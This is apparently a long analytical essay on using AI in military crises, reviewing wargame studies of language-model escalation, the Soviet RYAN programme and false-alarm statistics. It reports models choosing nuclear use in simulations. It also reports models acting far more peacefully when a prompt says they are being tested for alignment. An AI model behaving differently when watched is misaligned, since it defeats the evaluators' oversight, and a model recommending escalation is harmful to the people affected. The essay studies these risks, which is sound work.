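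This failure to use context is easy to correct, because weather reports are available and engineers can list which weapons need a clear view. The Air Force said that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. It would be much harder to correct a plan that ignores an adversary's fears.

The volume of plans also supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is an average of more than 300 per problem. With 70% of them valid, about 90 of every 300 would be unworkable, and an officer who spent a minute on each plan would need five hours to read all 300. Software could remove most of the unworkable plans, since whether a plan can work is largely a question of fact. Somebody would still have to decide whether to save fuel, time or lives when choosing among the rest, and that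 decision becomes more important as plans become easier to produce.

In the later DASH-3 experiment, 97% of the best tool's options were valid, compared with 48% of the people's. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said the team saw no hallucinations (invented facts), according to Breaking Defense (2026). Both the percentages and Ohlund's statement are assessments by the organisation that ran the experiment. The percentages do not show who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Officers who prefer familiar methods might mark a strange but workable plan as invalid, and enthusiasts for the project might mark an unworkable one as valid.

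If a human team draws up three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being valid, there is an 86% chance that at least one is valid. But a commander carries out only one plan, so the result also depends on whether the team can identify a valid one, which the published percentages do not measure. A "viable and tactically valid" plan could also be unwise, for example if a strike on the convoy started a war that nobody wanted.

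### From a puzzle to a crisis

Both kinds of test leave out much of what makes a crisis difficult. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Players can also think for as long as necessary between moves, so the score does not show whether a model would answer in time in a crisis. The 55 games in Astra's official test cost about $475 each to run in the Standard harness, which a government could easily afford in a crisis. A human player cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

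In the games, every action has an immediate and definite result, so one unexpected result can disprove a theory. Evidence about an adversary's intentions is seldom so clear. Suppose the observer pulls some aircraft back to see how the adversary responds. A frightened adversary would halt its convoy 60% of the time, and one preparing to attack would do so 40% of the time to look harmless. Each halt multiplies by 1.5 the odds that the adversary is frightened rather than preparing to attack. An observer who started from even odds would need eight halts in a row, each an independent piece of evidence, to be more than 95% sure that the adversary was frightened.

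An adversary who knows about the test can halt its convoy as often when it is preparing to attack as when it is not, and then no number of halts would be evidence of its intentions. The guards in a maze do not study the player in order to deceive it. Experiments are also riskier in a crisis, because moving aircraft to learn how an adversary reacts may provoke the reaction, and the move cannot be undone.

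The goals also differ. Astra had to discover the aim of each game, but the designers had already fixed that aim, so Astra was predicting what they had in mind rather than exercising judgement. The observer of the convoy wants both to protect its aircraft and to avoid frightening the adversary, and these aims conflict. Completing a level confirms a player's guess, but nothing will confirm afterwards that a commander struck the right balance.

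*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do best where they already have enough knowledge of a field and can get exact feedback on their answers. Planning software can get such feedback on fuel, range and timing, but neither a model nor a human expert can get it on a forecast of a general's reaction. This limits how well developers can train a model for crises.

General-purpose models therefore look most useful for raising possibilities that nobody has listed. If one suggests that there has been an accident at the adversary's base, the duty officer can check by telephone, and she loses a few minutes if the suggestion is wrong. The same model's estimate that an attack is 8% or 40% likely deserves less trust, because high scores on puzzles and planning tasks do not show that its probabilities are well calibrated. Researchers have also tried language models in simulated crises, which are closer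 to the real problem because they can include an opponent and conflicting aims.

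## How do language models act in simulated military crises?

In a simulated crisis, researchers describe a conflict to a language model, give it the role of a leader or a leader's adviser, and ask it to choose an action. A convoy at a border would be a typical opening. Some simulations run for dozens of turns against an opponent, while others are a single decision.

### The experiments of 2024

Much of the later work builds on a design by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which one language model played eight invented nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, recount that all five models tested escalated at first and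 that no pattern predicted when. GPT-4-Base, which escalated the most, was the only model that had not been further trained using people's ratings of its replies.

Peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). It adds that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results with 12 newer models and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* has since adapted the design to more realistic conflicts.

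In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether models give consistent answers that same year. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these experiments the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that their decisions changed when researchers reworded a prompt or ran it again.

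### Which findings concern brittleness?

This research has found that models tend to escalate, that irrelevant wording changes their answers, and that they choose differently from people. People often merge these findings, but a model could show any one of these behaviours without the others. For example, a model that recommended a strike in every border crisis would be far too aggressive but consistent, and its users could learn to discount its advice. A model that disagrees with human players is not necessarily wrong, because the players may have misjudged the crisis.

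Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy after a change that a competent person would handle easily. Sensitivity to irrelevant wording is therefore the most direct evidence of it. Researchers usually cannot score accuracy in these simulations because nobody knows the right answer. But if a model recommends talks in one run and a nuclear threat in the next, given the same facts, at least one recommendation is probably a mistake, unless the two options are about equally good.

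A model should, however, respond to changes in the facts, such as a deadline or a new threat to the state's survival. Ignoring them would make its advice worse rather than more robust.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

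On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions without numbers. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

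| | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models do this "routinely". All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into a general attack. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear actions.

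No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have noticed that escalating gained territory. A person who wanted to win under these rules would seldom concede either. In a real crisis, a concession can also end a dispute that neither side wants, but the game's scoring did not reward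 this.

### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's scenarios that had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every appearance and won six of eight games. If deadlines made no difference, a split in wins at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The change in nuclear use is harder to attribute to chance. However, the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne cannot fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

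A human leader who is about to lose everything may also gamble, so taking more risks before a final turn is not in itself brittle. Still, an army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have expected restraint, but the model might have chosen a nuclear strike in a crisis with a fixed end.

The opponents' forecasts provide better evidence about unfamiliar situations. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of 85 points, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The models did much worse at some crucial moments near a deadline. In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint over 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini cited that restraint and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

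In another game, Gemini's written assessment even included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, but its forecast did not allow for one. This resembles the concept shift in the convoy example, because past restraint was good evidence of future restraint until the deadline approached, when it became much weaker evidence. The models had the deadline in their instructions but gave it too little weight. Payne had no human players in the same position, so the experiment cannot show whether a competent person would have predicted the strike.

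### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions on a much larger scale. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios without real country names. Of these, 76 were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers then used different real states as the decision-maker and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

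In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers recommended a nuclear option, but almost all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, but it used nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because this figure counts games rather than decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest of the gap probably reflects the set-up, since Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating and rules that rewarded escalation. A figure for how often language models use nuclear weapons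 therefore means little without a description of the game.

The more worrying result for a headquarters is how often a model's answers contradicted each other. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. On the remaining third, at least two of the five answers differed from the most common one. If every prompt has exactly one best answer, at least 18% of all the answers must have been wrong.

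Some of this variation may be harmless, because two options can be almost equally good. That explanation is less convincing for the 24% of prompts on which a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The order of the options, which the researchers shuffled between runs, probably explains little of the variation, because the models only slightly preferred particular positions in the list in the escalation scenarios.

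If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a given briefing, an officer who asks it once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation. Asking ten times gives an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating the question is easy, and disagreement between the answers is a useful warning, but agreement offers weaker reassurance. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which most often recommended nuclear use, was also the most consistent model on the escalation prompts, giving five identical answers on 72% of them.

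People are inconsistent too, as Goldberg's study of clinicians showed. Jensen and colleagues did not collect experts' answers to their scenarios, so nobody knows whether officers who saw the same briefing five times would contradict themselves less often than the models did.

The models' answers also depended on which state they were advising. Averaged across the eight models, 31% of answers were nuclear for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. States have different nuclear doctrines, so not all of this variation should be counted as sensitivity to irrelevant wording. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers about China referred to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The experiment cannot distinguish sound knowledge of a country's doctrine from a stereotype about the country.

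The effects were smaller for sentences stating that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. These sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change it significantly for the other models. An adviser could reasonably respond to a threat to national survival, so these results are also weak evidence of brittleness.

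Results for one type of decision did not carry over to others. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, yet both almost always advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons. A commander who had seen a model give cautious advice in one area would have little reason to expect caution in another.

### The same question in Japanese

Changing the language of a scenario should affect a model's decision less than changing the country. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advises a nation called Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a fictional resource. After nine rounds of rising tension, Alpha has armed its nuclear weapons, and the model chooses a level of pressure for the last round from 0 to 10, where 10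 is a nuclear launch. Beta has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, so a launch guarantees victory.

Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and ran each combination of model, language and position 30 times. The percentages below show how often three of the models launched.

| | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
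| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, English | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, Japanese | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, English | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Japanese | 100% | 93% | 97% |

In some positions, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro launched much less often when the simulation was run in Japanese than in English, though 0 launches in 30 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Other languages sometimes increased launches. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in 53% of the English runs but in all the French and Portuguese ones. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

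Another Claude model had translated the prompts, so a poor translation could have caused the difference. To check this, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt in which Alpha was winning and changed only the language it had to write its reasoning in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, so translation cannot be the whole explanation. When the prompt was also in Japanese, it launched in 7% of runs.

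This check also showed an effect in English alone. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs with the English prompt. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised that to 93%, although the facts and the language were the same. A human adviser would be very unlikely to reverse a recommendation on nuclear war after being asked to show their working in English.

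The prompts did not mention civilians or ethics, but Claude Sonnet often brought them up, especially in Japanese and French. In the 30 English runs with Alpha winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 where it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The study cannot show whether the moral vocabulary led to the restraint. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims more strongly than English ones do. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check.

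### When a model learns that it is being tested

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 models each play a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war and rate their willingness from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as either low or high, and every model rated all 32 combinations ten times. The models then repeated the ratings with only one change to the prompt, an extra opening sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

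The extra sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, but afterwards the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, though some also gave more weight to civilians.

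The sentence contains no information about the war, so this is clear evidence that irrelevant wording affects the model's answers. People might also answer more cautiously if they knew that someone was judging their values, but Chupilkin did not test any people. The result is still a serious problem for an army that wants to test a model before using it. If the test is recognisable as a test, the model may appear more peaceful than it will be in real use, and may appear to weigh the facts differently.

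### Do people play differently?

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had played four simulations at American universities. One simulation was about a wildfire, and the others were about the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic. The models received the same reading material as the students and the same lists of three to six actions for each decision.

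In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%. Random picks from three to six options would match 17% to 33% of the time, so by then the models matched the students little more often than chance. But only one group of students played each actor in each simulation. Two groups of students might also have disagreed, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from the players being machines.

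The students' actions became more severe from the first round to the second, as did those of every model. Claude and Gemini escalated the most, and the students' choices fell somewhere in the middle of the range. Escalation in simulations is therefore not unique to language models. The scenarios may encourage it, because their writers want something to happen. Military professionals might have acted differently from the students.

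*Not Yet* (2026) reports that people's strategies clearly beat those of language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a more abstract contest. Each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the opponent's allocation, and the larger force wins each battlefield. The models proposed plausible allocations, but these were less well suited to the other players' choices. Unlike most crisis simulations, this game has a score that measures who played better. But it has no diplomacy or ambiguous warnings, and winning has no downside, so the result is weak evidence about whether models would misread a convoy.

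### Can simple instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users can control escalation with simple measures. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They expected this model to be harder to control than larger commercial models.

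They tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They also tried three short additions to the prompt and ran each version ten times. The table gives the average escalation score per nation.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
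| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against risks first | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to consider de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

When instructed to consider de-escalation, the model took no nuclear actions in any run, and violent actions fell by more than 80%. The nations still became more hostile over the 14 days, but their final score was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

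These large effects took almost no effort to produce, and they show that the escalation in the original experiment was not inevitable. However, Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, and only in the neutral scenario. They left out the invasion and cyberattack scenarios, so their results don't show whether the measures still work after an attack.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that a lower temperature would always help. Let *p(i)* be the probability of option *i* at a temperature of 1. At temperature *T*, it becomes

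p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a model in a calm scenario has a 30% chance of choosing a strike and a 70% chance of choosing talks. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a strike falls to 16%, and at 0.01 it is practically zero. Now suppose an invasion raises the initial chance of a strike to 60%. At 0.5 it becomes 69%, and at 0.01 the model chooses a strike practically every time. Real models choose words one after another, which makes the calculation more complicated, but the principle is the same. A low temperature makes the likeliest answer more likely, whether or not it is peaceful.

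Lowering the temperature would make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. An officer who used disagreement between runs as a warning would lose it. Irrelevant changes in wording could still alter the model's answer, because they can change which answer is most likely.

Instructions are more likely to keep working when the scenario changes. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its original level, at least in English. This suggests that a few sentences of instruction can also reduce escalation in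 a tenser situation, though a dispute between allies is still far from a war.

However, GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games disappeared when there was a deadline. That restraint presumably came from training, so it is only partly comparable to restraint produced by an instruction, but it shows that a model that is peaceful in one scenario may not be in another. Before relying on such instructions, an army would have to test them in scenarios with invasions, deadlines and accidents.

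A model with a lower escalation score does not necessarily give better advice. Elbaum and Panter note that their experiment does not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to take territory from it because it did not respond seriously. A model instructed to consider de-escalation first might give good advice about a convoy on exercise but bad advice about one opening an attack.

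### How much do the simulations resemble a real crisis?

Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore describe how models act in a game, and the same models might refuse if an officer asked them directly. Chupilkin's test sentence had the opposite effect, making models more peaceful. An experiment could overstate or understate how aggressive a model would be in a headquarters, depending on how the model interprets the situation.

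The games also leave out most of what makes nuclear war terrible. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and ruled out retaliation. Launching was the best move under those rules, so a model that launched every time was playing correctly. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that held leaders back during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. But people playing a wargame may lack that fear too, because they know nobody will die. It would be fairer to compare models with people playing the same game than with Kennedy and Khrushchev.

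Lists of options restrict what a model can recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. Most of the alternatives they proposed, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, combined listed options or attached conditions. Two experts compared each alternative with the model's usual answer, and at least one of them judged that the two matched in 70% of cases. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight were more peaceful or cooperative than the usual answer and four were more forceful. The lists therefore do not seem to have created the models' tendencies, but they left out the conditions. All 14 alternatives on arms control proposed conditional cooperation, which the models could not express when they had to choose between cooperating and refusing.

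The models' training data may matter more for unfamiliar crises. It contains a great deal of Cold War strategy, including works that treat battlefield nuclear weapons as usable, and Payne's two states closely resemble the powers those works discuss. A model may be continuing a familiar story instead of assessing the crisis described. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions, and that each kept its style when it switched sides. So the descriptions did not dictate every move, but all three models could still have picked up from the same works the idea that such weapons are usable.

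Payne deliberately avoided states with no historical parallel because he considered them a separate and arguably less policy-relevant question. That question would be more relevant to a commander facing a crisis without precedent. None of these experiments measures how much worse a model's decisions become as a scenario differs more from its training data.

Developers also replace models faster than researchers can study them. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon. Chupilkin tested 20 models, including several more recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and a single sentence still changed all their answers, so sensitivity to wording has persisted through at least one generation of models. No comparable results exist for GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than its predecessors on unfamiliar puzzles.

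## How could a wrong assessment escalate a conflict?

In the simulated crises, an action took effect as soon as a model chose it. In a real headquarters, a wrong assessment can escalate a conflict only if a person or another machine acts on it and the adversary then reacts. People could stop this at several points, but the best one depends on how the error arose.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three ways failures of military AI could lead to escalation. An attack that uses AI, or interferes with an enemy's AI, could cause unforeseen failures. A badly trained or insecure system could give leaders false information. Leaders who discovered that someone had tampered with one of their own systems might escalate deliberately if war already seemed close. False information can mean a false alarm or a misreading of the adversary's intentions, which need different remedies.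 Two automated systems could also escalate a conflict by reacting to each other.

### A false warning that prompts action

In the simplest case, software reports an attack that is not happening, and a commander believes the report or a machine acts on it automatically. The adversary sees the response, such as bombers taking off, finds it threatening, and responds in kind instead of waiting or asking for an explanation.

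Tadjdeh's *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong* recounts a fictional example written by analysts at the same centre. In this story of phantom missile launches, US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, relies on a new missile defence system that detects attacks and can launch interceptors by itself. Launching automatically saves time against real missiles, but it removes the human check that allowed Petrov to stop the Soviet alarm in 1983.

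Even when a person makes the decision, they rely on a warning that software has already processed. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes what would probably follow a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula. Software would process and combine readings from sensors on the ground and in space, then send the result through data links and command networks to a decision-maker. Each layer speeds up the warning but gives an attacker another target. The decision-maker may also be unable to tell whether the warning is based on five sensors or one.

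Even after believing an alarm, the observer can check it before acting, as American officers did with the report on the Chinese ship. It can also choose a response that is easy to reverse and hard to mistake for an attack, such as having crews board their aircraft but not take off. These measures help least when a missile is minutes away.

### When two alarms have one cause

Even rare false alarms add up during a long crisis. Suppose the observer has two warning systems, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. If all the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

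Independence means that an error in one system does not make an error in the other more likely. This assumption fails if the same event can mislead both systems, for example because they use the same satellite or learned from the same data, or because an unusual exercise looks like an attack to both. The table shows how shared causes of error change the result when each system keeps its 1% daily rate.

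| False alarms with a shared cause | At least one false alarm in 30 days | Both systems wrong on the same day at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.3% |
| Half | 36% | 14% |
| All | 26% | 26% |

When two warning systems share causes of false alarms, fewer days have a false alarm because more of the alarms coincide. But staff are likely to treat a second alarm as confirmation of the first. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 10,000, and each system independently detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without one. If the false alarms were also independent, two alarms on the same day would raise the chance of an attack to about 47%. If half of each system's false alarms had a shared cause, the chance would be under 2%.

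Errors on different days are not independent either, because a software fault may last a week. In a crisis, the adversary also moves more of its forces, which creates more chances for the systems to produce errors just when leaders are more likely to believe an attack is happening. Engineers can estimate how much two systems have in common only by investigating the cause of every false alarm, including those that nobody took seriously.

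### A misread intention

An assessment can be right about what the adversary is doing but wrong about why. As with the convoy, the observer may then take precautions that alarm the adversary, whose own preparations seem to confirm the mistaken assessment and prompt further precautions. A second satellite would not correct the mistake, because the first one detected the trucks accurately.

This loop continues only if each side regards its own preparations as defensive and the other's as threatening, and the observer's assessment leaves out the possibility that the adversary may be responding to the observer's own actions. The observer can break the loop by entering its own alerts and deployments into the software, telling the adversary what they are for, or not matching the adversary's next move.

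### The Soviet RYAN programme

The Soviet Union tried to use a computer to help detect hostile intent. At a secret meeting in May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced a programme to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack, according to the Nuclear Museum. It was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad would look for signs of preparation, and a computer would weigh them together faster than analysts could.

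Miles shows in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Some were military, such as faster maintenance of nuclear missiles or the distribution of protective suits to troops. Others included large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, museums closing to evacuate their collections and officials abruptly leaving dinners. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* adds that the KGB wanted to know about the White House car park.

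Most of these indicators have ordinary explanations, and a long list makes coincidences almost certain. If each of the 292 indicators had an independent 2% chance of appearing in a peaceful month, about six would appear in an average month, and a month with none would occur roughly once in 30 years. If anxious superiors asked officers to look harder, and the officers then reported twice as many indicators, Moscow would receive about 12 a month without any change in American behaviour. Moscow could correct for this only if it knew how many indicators the officers had checked for and not found.

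The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board identified much the same problem in a secret 1990 report. It described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders prompted more reports through RYAN, and the reports worried them more.

KGB officers saw some of the danger. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a KGB general warning East German intelligence not to be deceived by a relatively large number of indicators. About a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack would not need every preparation on the list. The general wanted to keep only the indicators indispensable for an attack, and thought it would be even better to obtain the enemy's actual plans.

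The KGB gave officers abroad one or two tasks in each of five areas rather than the list, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid formulaic reports. The officers had to cover RYAN in their monthly reports. The monthly deadline may have encouraged them to pass on weak signs, but proving this would require comparing their reports with what they had seen.

Accounts differ on how much the Soviets relied on the computer during the war scare. The advisory board wrote that they were "highly dependent on a computer model", according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. The model used a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements. But Miles found that RYAN was still a research project in a KGB institute in the autumn of 1983. That October, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet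 to be taken".

Many officials also distrusted the idea. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted that American computers often mistook flocks of geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks. He thought his government should be equally sceptical of its own scientists' systems. Markus Wolf, who wrote the 1984 note as head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

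### How close did 1983 come to war?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the start of a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later claimed that messages from Moscow that week showed fear that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The advisory board took seriously the possibility that Moscow had this fear. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) calls the war scare a "dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation".

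Miles rejects the idea of a near miss. He argues that most of the evidence goes back to Gordievsky, whose smuggled documents show that RYAN existed but do not connect it with the exercise. Warsaw Pact intelligence services had watched similar exercises every year. Russian memoirs do not mention Able Archer, and several Russian sources name the downing of a Korean airliner on 1 September as the most dangerous event of the period. A Soviet fighter had shot down the airliner, which Soviet officials took for a spy plane, killing 269 people. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 also concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war.

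Miles has the stronger case on RYAN, because records from the time show that it was unfinished. The evidence about fear in Moscow is less complete, because the KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars. Even the advisory board wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned". Soviet leaders could also have feared an attack without RYAN. The events of 1983 are therefore weak evidence that a computer model can bring states close to nuclear war, but RYAN still shows how hard it is to choose indicators of an attack that has never happened.

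One American decision that week shows how the loop could be broken. Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw that Warsaw Pact forces had raised their alert level and instructed that American forces should not raise theirs. If Moscow was afraid, his restraint may have prevented a further round of reactions. It would have done serious harm only if the alert had been the start of a real attack.

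### Forecasting China's reactions

American commanders in the Pacific later turned to a tool that calculates "strategic friction" between the United States and China. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who was briefed on it in Hawaii in December 2021, said there was a need to look at "a far broader set of indicators", according to The Standard's *US designs software to predict China's reaction to military activity*. If the tool correctly warned that an arms sale or a congressional visit would provoke an outsized reaction, officials could change their plans before a cycle of escalation began.

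The Next Web's *The US says it has a tool* (2021) pointed out that an American official gave little detail about how the tool works. The American Conservative asked whether the tool might shield military leaders from accountability. Public reporting on it seems to have ended in 2021, so it is unclear whether the command still uses it or how its forecasts turned out.

The command could test the tool by defining an outsized reaction in advance and recording each forecast before the American action. Analysts could then compare the tool's forecasts with those of China specialists, and with a simple rule that China will react as it did last time. If the tool predicted 80% of outsized reactions and the specialists 60%, analysts would need about 80 such reactions to show the difference reliably. At five a year, that would take 16 years, and China's policies would probably change in the meantime.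 The tool had less than two years of data when Hicks saw it.

Nobody can observe how China would have reacted to a cancelled visit, so cancelled plans would leave a gap in the data, much as detained defendants did in the bail study. The command could fill part of the gap by letting some routine naval passages go ahead whatever the tool predicted.

### Two systems that react to each other

Two automated systems can escalate a conflict even if each works as its designers intended. For example, a drone might turn towards a ship, the ship's software switches on a targeting radar, the drone's software treats the radar as a threat, and so on. This happens only if both sides let machines respond without human approval and the responses tend to be stronger than whatever provoked them.

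A conflict grows when each response is stronger than the last, and rapid responses can leave no time to intervene. If each response were 20% stronger than the last and took ten seconds, the exchange would be about 237 times as intense after five minutes and 30 responses as at the start, provided neither side had run out of weapons. An officer who needed those five minutes to understand the situation would be too late. If each response were 20% weaker than the last, the exchange would have practically died out in the same time.

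*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame that explored this danger. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but the conflict spread to people, and the first deaths sharply raised the tension.

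The players also gave their machines different degrees of autonomy to signal resolve. This is risky because giving machines more freedom leaves a player less able to stop them. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If one side pulled its ships back to calm the situation, the other side's software might treat the withdrawal as a chance to advance. A single exploratory game can show that such a sequence is possible, but not how likely it is.

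Financial markets provide a real example of programs reacting to each other. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, recounts how the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 9% in five minutes on 6 May 2010. A large sale of share futures set off trading programs that rapidly sold to one another, and people worsened the fall by selling too. The exact cause remains uncertain. Afterwards, markets introduced "circuit breakers" that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast.

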